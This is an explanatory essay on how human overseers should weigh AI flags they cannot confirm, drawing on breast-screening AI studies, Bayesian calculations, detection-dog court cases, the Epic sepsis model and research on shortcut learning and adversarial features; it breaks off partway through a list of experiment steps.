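# Acting on AI flags that a human cannot confirm

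## The problem, and what a single flag is worth

Hospitals and other organisations use machine-learning software to search large amounts of material and flag the cases that need attention. A flag can be an outline around a spot on an X-ray, a risk score above some cut-off, or a warning beside a clause in a contract. A person, the overseer, decides what to do about the flag and is responsible for the decision. Usually the overseer can look at what was flagged and settle the matter quickly. A flag is unconfirmable when the overseer examines the same material, sees nothing wrong, and must still either act on the flag or dismiss it. Most of what researchers know about such flags comes from medicine, where a patient's later history often shows whether the flag was correct.

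In BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. A 69-year-old woman's routine screening there ended without a cancer diagnosis, and doctors found breast cancer 623 days later. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a commercial AI system's output for her earlier screening image. The system gave the image 10, the highest score on its scale, and marked the place where the tumour later appeared. Four breast radiologists then reviewed the image alongside the AI mark and the later diagnostic images, so they knew where to look and what had grown there. They classed the mammogram as "true negative", the category for images with no visible abnormal finding.

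The study started from women who turned out to have cancer, but many women who never develop it get the same top score, so the result doesn't show that radiologists should have acted on the score alone. Koch and colleagues estimate that recalling everyone with that score, whatever the radiologists saw, would raise the recall rate to roughly two to four times its current level. Ignoring the score would leave some cancers to grow and might also bring legal trouble. UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, an account of a recent review of the commercial tools, reports that it is not yet clear how clinicians should respond to a high score when the mammogram shows no abnormality.

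The difficulty reaches beyond radiology, because the European Union's AI Act and much other regulation rely on human oversight to keep high-risk systems safe. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, self-control, fitting intentions and sufficient knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access). An overseer who cannot confirm a flag still has the power to act but lacks some of this knowledge. They add that the knowledge need not be perfect, only good enough for the overseer's purpose. A well-founded probability that the flag is right might therefore be enough, even for an overseer who cannot see what the AI flagged.

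### Four kinds of disagreement

Sometimes the overseer has overlooked something. *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* (Russo) describes a study at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, where an algorithm ran silently on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries while radiologists read them as usual. The algorithm marked 101 findings that were absent from the radiologists' reports. Specialist neuroradiologists reviewed them, accepting 55 as real aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) and rejecting the other 46. A competent person can check flags like these by looking for a bulge at the marked place.

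In other disagreements, the overseer has seen everything the flag points to but weighs it differently than the AI does. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) call this a comprehension difference in *Attribution and Persuasion*, an economic model of AI advice. They distinguish it from an attention difference, in which the person missed a feature. Their example is a gap in a job applicant's employment history, which a manager takes as a warning and an AI system treats as irrelevant to future performance. In radiology, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* similarly divides reading errors into perceptual and interpretive ones.

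Marking a feature more clearly does not resolve a disagreement about how suspicious it is. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 mammograms that two AI models had both placed in their top 5% for risk, although the women had no cancer diagnosis in the following six years. In about 70% of them, the only marked feature was calcification (small deposits of calcium). The reviewing radiologists could see the deposits, and they scored 76% of the mammograms as normal. They were right, but they knew beforehand that none of these women had cancer, which makes calcifications easier to dismiss. In a quarter of the cancers that the same team reviewed, calcifications were also the only feature at the tumour site.

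A third possibility is that the overseer cannot perceive the cue at all. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification*, a review of work on pancreatic cancer, describes a model by Mukherjee and colleagues for CT scans taken before diagnosis, when radiologists cannot see the disease. The researchers had such scans from 155 patients and ordinary scans from 265 controls. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.98 and the radiologists 0.66. A radiologist who rechecks such a scan because of a flag, and again sees a normal pancreas, has learned very little from the second look.

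Finally, a check may exist but be too expensive to use on everyone. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds breast cancers that mammography misses, but scanners are expensive and qualified staff are scarce, so the trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* used an AI score to choose whom to scan.

Pointing to a finding lets the overseer confirm it only if it was simply overlooked. The flag stays unconfirmed if the AI weighs the evidence differently, uses cues people cannot perceive, or would need a check that takes too many resources. To the overseer, each of these cases can look exactly like a false alarm. They also occur together. Koch and colleagues reviewed 120 interval cancers with the top AI score. Interval cancers surface between a screening that did not find them and the next scheduled one. The system had marked the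 right place in 93. With hindsight, the radiologists judged 13 of these 93 plainly visible on the earlier image. Another 12 showed subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified a recall, and 31 showed non-specific signs that probably would not have. The remaining 37 were classed as "true negatives", although the radiologists found no feature in only 24 of them and saw one they considered harmless in the other 13.

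### From error rates to the worth of a flag

A made-up example with round numbers, loosely modelled on breast screening, shows what a flag is worth before anyone looks at the case. Take 10,000 cases, of which 60 are true, meaning that the thing looked for is present. The base rate is the share of true cases, here 0.6%. (Norwegian screening in 2017–2021 had 6.2 screen-detected and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, so 0.8% in all.)

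The aid's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 48 of the 60 true cases. Its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. At 95% specificity, it flags 5% of the 9,940 harmless cases, or 497. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which here is 48 out of 545, or 8.8%.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

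P(true | flag) = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a case is true start at 60 to 9,940, about 1 to 166. A flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of flags among true cases divided by the rate among harmless ones. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16, so the odds become roughly 1 to 10.

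Most of an aid's flags can therefore be wrong even when its likelihood ratio is large. Real screening gives a similar result. Martiniussen and colleagues report that when the top 5% of scores count as flags, slightly less than 90% of the flagged mammograms do not represent cancer. The pancreatic model shows how far the base rate alone can change the share of correct flags. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* reports that what is evidently the same model correctly classified 95% of the scans from future patients and 90% of the control scans. In a group with the study's mix of 155 patients to 265 controls, about 85% of its flags would be correct. Among 10,000 people of whom 60 have the disease, it would raise 57 true flags and 994 false ones, so about 5% would be correct. These calculations assume that the error rates are known, but establishing them for a real aid is hard.

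### What "I see nothing" does to a flag

The 8.8% is an average over all flags, and an overseer who has looked at the case has more information than that. Suppose the human in the example catches 45 of the 60 true cases and clears 97% of the harmless ones. That is roughly as accurate as two radiologists reading together. UCLA Health reports that in a trial with more than 105,000 women, ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%.

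Suppose also, for the moment, that the aid's errors and the human's are independent given the truth. The aid then flags 80% of the true cases the human caught and 80% of those the human missed, and its false alarms are likewise independent of the human's. Of the 545 flags, about 51 are on cases the human also finds suspicious, and 36 of these (71%) are true. In the other 494 the human sees nothing suspicious, and only 12 of these (2.4%) are true.

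When the human finds nothing, the chance that a flagged case is true falls from 8.8% to 2.4%, or one in 41. The flag still carries information, because among all 9,657 cases that the human clears, with or without a flag, only 15 are true, about one in 640.

That last step assumes that the human and the aid make independent errors, which is a convenient and common assumption. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes it as an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the algorithm has access to the other's output. Keeping the outputs separate is easy, but it does not make the errors independent, because two readers who never communicate can still fail on the same images. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends the assumption for easy cases, where human mistakes are few and more or less random, but warns that it can fail when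 human and model share systematic weaknesses, for instance with particular groups of people or visual artefacts. Unconfirmed true flags come from the 15 cases that a competent human missed rather than from the easy cases, and whatever made those 15 hard for the human to detect may also have made them hard for the aid.

The aid flags 48 of the 60 true cases and the human caught 45, so the aid must flag at least 3 of the 15 cases that the human missed. At most, it flags all 15. The table shows both extremes and two points between them. Its last column is the excess joint error, a measure from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). This is how much more often the human and the AI are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent, given here as a share of the 60 true cases.

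| Missed cases that the aid flags | Unconfirmed flags that are true | Share correct | Excess joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 15 | 3 of 485 | 0.6% | +15 points |
| 6 of 15 | 6 of 488 | 1.2% | +10 points |
| 12 of 15 (independence) | 12 of 494 | 2.4% | 0 |
| 15 of 15 | 15 of 497 | 3.0% | −5 points |

The aid's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, and so are the human's. The worth of an unconfirmed flag also depends on the error correlation, the degree to which the aid and the human are wrong on the same cases. An overseer who knew both sets of error rates perfectly, but not this correlation, could not tell a flag worth 0.6% from one worth five times as much.

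In real data, the AI and the human miss the same cancers much more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) ran the AI system on 1,254 cancers from the Norwegian programme. The system gave its top score to 79.9% of them, and the radiologists' screening had failed to detect 24%. These figures almost exactly match the AI's sensitivity and the human's miss rate in the example. But the system gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that screening had caught and only 40.0% of those that surfaced later. Forty per cent of the 15 in the example is 6, the second row of the table. The system also gave its top score to 9.1% of the women with a negative outcome, compared with 5% in the example. That many false alarms would reduce the 1.2% to about 0.7%.

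Some interval cancers grow fast and did not exist on the day of the screening, so no reader, human or AI, could have caught them. This makes the 40% look worse than it should. But the same gap appears where the tumours were probably already present. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in the second breast of women under surveillance in South Korea. Radiologists missed 211 of them on the mammogram, and doctors found those by ultrasound, MRI or other means. The AI system picked up 84% of the cancers that the radiologists had seen on the mammogram and 31% of those they had missed.

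An AI flag may be worth even less when radiologists cannot see the cancer in retrospect. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three Swiss and German radiologists 90 normal mammograms mixed with those of women who later had interval cancers, without telling them which were which. Of the 119 cancers that the AI system could also score, the panel would have investigated 37 further and passed 82. The system gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51.4% of the 37 and 13.4% of the 82. The second figure is exactly the share in the manufacturer's reference group of women without cancer, so the likelihood ratio at that cut-off is 1, and a flag does not change the probability that such a cancer is present. Only 11 of the 82 women had high scores, and a different system might do better. However,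 *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), an American study of another tool, also found that the AI more often flagged, and more accurately located, cancers that had been visible on the earlier image.

The value of a flag can also be estimated directly from mammograms that readers have called negative. RSNA's *AI identifies interval breast cancer* describes a British study of 134,217 mammograms in which the readers had found no cancer; 524 of the women (0.39%) later had an interval cancer. The researchers scored the images with Mirai, a deep-learning model that estimates future risk. Applied Radiology's *AI Algorithm Could Refine Breast Cancer Screening* adds that the top fifth of the scores contained 42.4% of the interval cancers. That is about 222 cancers among some 26,800 women, or 0.8%, so flagged women had about twice the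 average probability of cancer over a three-year screening interval. This is a real gain, but much smaller than the fifteenfold rise in the example with independent errors, though flagging one woman in five is also a loose cut-off.

Overlap in the false alarms has the opposite effect. If the human were also suspicious of 298 of the aid's 497 false flags, the most possible, only 199 false flags would be left that the human did not find suspicious. Adding the 12 true flags gives 211, of which 5.7% are true. An overseer should take a flag most seriously when it comes from an aid that shares the overseer's false alarms but not the overseer's blind spots.

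An overseer who treats the two judgements as independent when they overlap commits what *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect. In the example, this overseer would put every unconfirmed flag at 2.4%, even when the right answer is 0.6%.

### When the probability is high enough

Whether 2.4% is a lot depends on what acting involves. Let p be the probability that the flag is true, B the net benefit of acting on a true flag, and C the cost of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when

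p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

If acting on a true flag does 99 times as much good as acting on a false one does harm, the threshold for acting is a 1% chance that the flag is true. If the good and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. People often assume 50% without noticing, as though acting on a flag meant declaring that it is probably right. Li and colleagues set the threshold at one half in their model for simplicity, and note that in practice classifier designers usually adjust it to balance the harm from the two kinds of error.

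In this example, the action is a further scan, with B = 99 and C = 1. If errors are independent, following up all 494 unconfirmed flags gains 12 × 99 = 1,188 and loses 482, for a net gain of 706. If the aid finds only 3 of the 15 missed cases, the same policy gains 297 and still loses about 482, so leaving the flags alone would be better. The scans are worthwhile only if the aid finds at least 5 of the 15. At the Norwegian figure of 6, the policy has a small net gain, provided that false alarms stay at 5%.

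If an irreversible operation does as much harm when it is needless as it does good when it is needed, the threshold is 50%. No row of the table comes near that, though the 71% for flags that the human shares would exceed it. The same unconfirmed flag can therefore justify a scan but not surgery. Rigley reports in *AI spots breast cancer too small for doctors to see* that medical staff missed a small tumour in Yvonne Cook, a woman from Aberdeen, but the AI's flag led to an invitation to another test, which found the cancer.

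Low thresholds like this are already in use. According to Diagnostics World News (2026), the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's 2026 guidelines recommend that women aged 35 and over consider an MRI in addition to a yearly mammogram if an AI reading of the image puts their five-year risk of breast cancer above 1.7%. Under the formula, that cut-off corresponds to a benefit about 58 times the cost. The comparison is loose because a five-year risk differs from the chance that a tumour is present today.

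B and C are harder to estimate than they look in the algebra. A false recall causes anxiety, and Martiniussen and colleagues note that women who have had one are less likely to return for later screening. A true flag can also do harm if it leads to treatment of a cancer that would never have troubled the patient, and that harm must be subtracted from B. C also depends on how many flags are followed up. The human in the example already has suspicions about 343 cases. Following up the 494 unconfirmed flags as well would bring the total to 837, about two and a half times as many, which falls within the range that Koch and colleagues considered unacceptable for Norway. Once the scanners are fully booked, every scan for a false flag takes another patient's place, and the threshold rises.

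## What a track record can and cannot show

The calculations so far took the aid's error rates as given. In practice, people have to estimate them from a track record, a comparison of the aid's past outputs with what later proved true. The size of the record and how it was collected determine what conclusions it can support.

### How many checked cases a claim needs

Suppose an aid has made no errors in n checked cases. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a fallible aid can have a lucky run. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

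(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an AI makes no errors in n checked cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without an error, the true rate could still be 3%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. These figures assume that the checked cases are a fair sample of future cases.

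Only cases that could have revealed the error in question count towards n. To claim that an aid misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a hospital needs a record of about 300 cancers, all of which the aid flagged. At the 0.6% base rate in the earlier screening example, the hospital would have to follow about 50,000 women to find that many.

If a share s of the n cases in a track record were errors, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). For 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. The approximation is poor for small records, which need an exact binomial calculation.

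Courts sometimes have to judge reliability from a very small track record. The Idaho Supreme Court's *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt* (2026) concerns Payk, a police dog that alerted on seven vehicles in about two weeks. Officers found drugs or related evidence in three of them. Barritt, one of the drivers, argued that a dog with a 43% success rate was unreliable. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 7 is 10% to 82%, so the record cannot show whether Payk is usually right. Payk had also passed a certification that required him to find everything without a false alert. The court did not give the number of trials, but if there were 20, a perfect score would still be compatible with an error rate of 14%.

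### The record on disagreements

An aid's overall accuracy does not show whether a human should follow it when the two disagree. Suppose an aid and a human each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the aid is right on 950. On 930 of those, the human reached the same answer and needed no help. The two disagreed on 50 cases, of which the aid was right on 20 and the human on the other 30. The human was therefore right on 960 cases in total, and always siding with the aid would have lowered that to 950.

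Overall accuracy hides this completely. Another aid with the same 950 correct answers, working beside a weaker human, could be right on 45 of the 50 disagreements. (The human's total would then be 910.)

Even "20 out of 50" is too coarse for an overseer who cannot confirm a flag, because it includes cases in which the human was suspicious and the aid was not. The overseer needs the aid's accuracy on cases that it flagged and the human, judging alone, cleared. If the aid was right on 5 of 30 such cases, that figure is 17%. Even an excellent figure might not oblige anyone to defer to the aid, and an overall accuracy of 95% does not help settle whether they must.

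A track record of this kind takes a long time to build. In the screening example, 10,000 cases contained 15 cancers that the human missed, and following up the unconfirmed flags was worthwhile if the aid caught at least 5 of them. If it caught 6, the exact 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 16% to 68%, which easily includes the break-even rate of 32.5%. Researchers would need roughly 160 missed cancers to distinguish a true rate of 40% from break-even, which means following more than 100,000 women. The British study of 134,217 negative mammograms is about the right size, but a single hospital's first year with a new product is too small.

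Collecting the record also takes planning. Someone must save the human's verdict before the flag appears and then find out what was true. The Northwell aneurysm study did this by running its algorithm silently. Specialists accepted 54% of the findings that only the algorithm had marked, with an interval from 45% to 64%. But they could check those flags by looking at the scan again. When a second look can't settle a flag, someone has to find other evidence, and often nobody does.

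### Cases that nobody checks

People usually investigate a case because something about it seems suspicious. A track record therefore includes outcomes for flags that someone acted on, but not for dismissed flags or unflagged cases.

The US Supreme Court considered an extreme example in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). A sheriff's officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and his dog Aldo alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley, who could not smell what the dog smelled, searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. Aldo alerted on the same truck at a later stop, and that search turned up nothing of interest. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so they could not show how often the dog was wrong.

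The legal question was whether the alert gave Wheetley probable cause, a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Florida's supreme court had said that the state must produce the dog's full field record, including alerts after which officers found nothing, reasoning that it could reveal a handler who cues the dog or a dog that cannot tell lingering smells from actual drugs. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It pointed out that when a dog passes a car containing drugs, the officer does not search it, so the miss goes undetected. When a search finds nothing, the drugs may be too well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. The Court considered controlled tests a better measure of reliability because the organisers know where the drugs are. A satisfactory test record can be enough for probable cause unless the defendant successfully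 challenges it.

The Court was right that field records are faulty in both directions. But a controlled test measures sensitivity and specificity, and the officer at the roadside needs to know how likely an alert is to be correct. That probability, the positive predictive value, also depends on how many of the cars he approaches contain drugs. Suppose a dog ignores 60 empty cars out of 60 in training. By the 3/n rule, it might still alert on 5% of empty cars. If 20 of every 1,000 cars it sniffs contain drugs and it finds them all, at that rate it will also alert on 49 empty ones, and only 29% of its alerts will be correct. Officers choose suspicious cars, so the real base rate may be much higher, but a training exercise can't measure it.

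"A detection dog recognizes an odor, not a drug", the Court wrote, so an alert to the smell left in a car that no longer holds drugs is no mistake. This is a fair description of the dog's skill, but the driver is still searched and nothing is found. If a lingering smell can excuse the alert, hardly any failed search can count against the dog. In the Idaho case, the deputy explained all four of Payk's alerts that had led to no find. He had smelled marijuana himself in one vehicle, which independently supports that alert. In another case he relied on records showing that the occupants had a long drug history, an explanation that would be available for a great many false alerts. The Idaho court followed *Harris* and upheld the search, stressing that Barritt had not challenged the dog's training or its ability to detect odours.

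Both kinds of record are useful, because the test shows whether the aid can detect its target and the field record shows how often acting on it succeeds. In its brief to the Court in *Harris*, the privacy group EPIC called more broadly for background research and national standards to establish the reliability of future detection techniques.

Random audits correct much of the distortion caused by selective checking. An organisation randomly picks some dismissed flags and some unflagged cases and gives them the full investigation a suspicious case would get. In the screening example, the 9,455 unflagged cases contain 12 cancers, so an audit of 300 would probably find none. It makes more sense to audit a large share of the dismissed flags and a small share of everything else, then weight each result by how unlikely its selection was. If auditors examine one unflagged case in 50, each cancer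 they find there counts as 50. In cancer screening, some of this information arrives without extra investigation, because most missed tumours that matter eventually cause symptoms.

### When the answer key is an expert's opinion

Every track record needs a ground truth, the standard for scoring the outputs. Hogberg (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, notes that remote sensing has used the term since the 1960s. There it can mean a measurement taken at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of data collected from afar. In medical AI, the ground truth is often another interpretation of the same image.

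*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study of how managers at a large American radiology department, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. All five had impressive published results. One, which estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, had an area under the curve of 0.989. But when the managers tried the tools on their own patients, all five disappointed them.

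They looked for the reason in the labels. For three of the tools, the developers had used radiologists' judgement as the ground truth. For the two breast-imaging tools, they had used biopsies, along with a physician's diagnosis after a year in one case. But the department's own trials of those two tools relied on one radiologist's opinion for most cases, because proper follow-up takes too long. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one manager said of this standard. In one of the breast comparisons, the radiologists had judged each mammogram without the patient's earlier images, which the profession would regard as malpractice in ordinary work.

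The poor local results are therefore hard to interpret. The tools may have failed on new patients, or the local experts may have disagreed with the experts who labelled the developers' data. The department still went ahead with three of the tools, including the one for skeletal age, partly because its existing methods had no better basis.

If an AI aid is scored against what radiologists see in an image, every flag on something they cannot see counts as an error. Even an aid that detected invisible tumours perfectly would appear to raise false alarms. High agreement with experts can show that an aid is a good substitute for them, but not that it is right when they see nothing.

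The remedy is a standard from outside the material that both parties examined, such as a biopsy, a different kind of scan or the patient's later history. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents. A checker who reads only a paper's bibliography cannot tell a real reference from an invented one, and adding more checkers who read the same page doesn't help, so someone has to search the literature. Where no outside standard exists, as with the exact border of a brain tumour, the honest course is to report the result as agreement and state how often experts agree with each other.

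### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American health-records company, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. According to a commentary by Habib (2021), the model had 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity at the hospital's alert threshold, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that it classified about 80% of stays correctly. A model that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93%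 of stays, because so few patients had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from differences in the ground truth. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis differently. But a model that flags sepsis once doctors have recognised it is of little use to a hospital hoping to catch the cases they overlook.

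The result on overlooked patients was discouraging, although its size is unclear. MedCity News (2021) reports that the model identified sepsis in only 7% of patients whose diagnosis a clinician had missed. If that is a share of the missed patients, the model added almost nothing. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports 2,552 sepsis cases in total. If the 7% is a share of that total, the model found about 180 patients whom clinicians had missed, but it raised alerts on about 7,000 stays.

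This is now partly out of date, because Epic released a different model in 2022. Version 2 uses another statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. This time the developer's claims largely held up, and version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

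Two other groups ran version 2 without showing clinicians the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, covers three hospitals in the Tufts system, which had not retrained the model on local patients.

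| Evaluation | Version | Patient encounters | AUC | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 by site | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 by site | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, silent | 198,494 | 0.85–0.94 by definition | 11% at one threshold |
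| Tuttle and colleagues, per stay | 2, silent | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | 2, silent | 31,951 | 0.62 | 4% |

The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The per-stay method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never had it. The per-prediction method checks, at each hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. This is closer to the situation of a nurse responding to an alert, so the 4% figure is more relevant to her. When the researchers simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53.

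The definition of sepsis matters in a similar way. Dutta's team applied three established definitions to the same patients and counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, depending on the definition. Under Sepsis-3, a research definition, the model's AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In the four-system study, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers measured against the earliest sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. These results are decent evidence that version 2 detects sepsis before doctors suspect it, but how well it does so seems to vary between hospitals.

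Once staff can see the alerts, their reactions affect the record. Sepsis-3 counts patients as septic only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If staff see nothing wrong after a correct alert and nobody treats the patient, the record will show a false alarm. An alert can also prompt cultures and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, and the record may then show a success. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, though the number of sepsis diagnoses did not change noticeably after version 2 arrived.

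Successful treatment distorts the figures in the opposite direction. If staff act on 100 correct warnings and prevent organ damage in 60 patients, only the other 40 develop the outcome that would have confirmed the warning, so the aid appears to be wrong most of the time.

Silent trials avoid all of these effects, and they capture what clinicians do without the flag, which the record on disagreements requires. But nobody benefits from correct flags while the trial lasts. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position could show the flags for a random half of patients and compare outcomes between the two halves. This measures the benefit of the flags directly, even when nobody can tell which ones were correct.

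The track record also has to come from the same site and the same version of the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare one of 37, on the same 100-point scale. Some of the variation reflects how ill the patients were and how early their sepsis began. Models can also fail at a new site because they learnt shortcuts, cues that predicted the answer only in the training data. The four-system study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally. Similarly, 300 error-free cases under an old version do not put a 1% bound on the new version's error rate. Before an update goes live, the hospital can quickly re-test the model on stored cases with known outcomes, then run it silently on current patients for a short time.

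### When people adapt to the aid

A record can go out of date even if neither the software nor the patients change. Clinicians who get used to an alert may order tests sooner, or look less carefully when no alert appears, and their errors then differ from those in the silent trial. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe such changes as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. People who want to avoid detection also adapt. One of the cars where Payk alerted but nothing was found contained several air fresheners, which the deputy took as an attempt to mask a smell.

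Sometimes the aid and its user adapt to each other. In *State v. Pendleton*, an earlier case that the Idaho Supreme Court discusses in its Barritt opinion, video of a dog named Edo suggested that he might not have been sniffing for drugs. An expert supported the suspicion that Edo had learnt to act out a search with his handler for a treat. Certification can miss this if the handler knows where the drugs are, because the dog can pass the test by following the handler's cues. The trial judge ordered the state to hand over four months of field records, with video of every sniff.

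Blind testing guards against such cueing, since a handler who doesn't know the answer cannot give it away. Harris raised the lack of blind testing in his brief to the US Supreme Court, but the justices refused to consider it because he had not raised it at trial. Software needs an equivalent precaution. Evaluators can hide the test cases from both the vendor and the staff, replace them regularly, and continue the random audits for as long as the aid is in use, giving recent results more weight than old ones.

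## What the machine may be responding to

An aid's past accuracy helps predict whether its next flag is right only while the cue behind its flags keeps predicting the same thing. An overseer who can see the cue can judge whether that will continue, but a cue that nobody can see may be a signal, an artefact or a shortcut.

A signal is a pattern that the target itself produces, such as the slight distortion a tumour causes in the breast tissue around it. An artefact is a reproducible pattern that the instrument or the processing creates. Suppose a scanner's sharpening software leaves a faint grain in its images that is heavier over tumours. The grain predicts cancer wherever that software runs, even though it is not in the patient's body. A shortcut predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that fail elsewhere. If one clinic took most of the cancer images in the training data, and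 its machine prints a date in the corner, an aid can score well by detecting the date, which also comes from the instrument but has no connection with tumours.

Developers usually test an aid on images that they set aside from the collection used to train it. All three cues work as well on those images as on the rest, so a good score doesn't show which of them the aid is using. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays had learnt to recognise where an image came from. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes that result and a similar one for COVID-19 models, which had learnt to recognise the institution instead of the disease.

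A model that recognises only the hospital can still appear to detect pneumonia. In a made-up example, hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 10 of them with pneumonia. If the model scores every image from A above every image from B, its AUC on the pooled images is 0.78, which is within the range that Epic reported for its first sepsis model. Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 and its flags don't help the doctor identify which patients have pneumonia. Calculating the AUC for each hospital separately would reveal the problem, but testing on a random fifth of the pooled images would not.

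### A network that learns from wrong labels

Some cues that people cannot see predict the right answer in images that are new to the network. The best-known evidence comes from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to misclassify the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these errors often come from the network using features that are predictive, though many researchers had regarded such errors as faults in the network.

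They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for prediction, but a change too small to see can make it misleading. For example, a faint texture might predict "dog" as well as a dog's ears do, yet a tiny change could turn it into the texture that predicts "cat". The ears are a robust feature because no invisible change to the pixels removes them.

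Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It had five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class, say "cat" for a photograph of a dog. Adjust the pixels slightly until the network classifies the photograph as a cat. A person still sees the same dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat".
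4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels alone.
5. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

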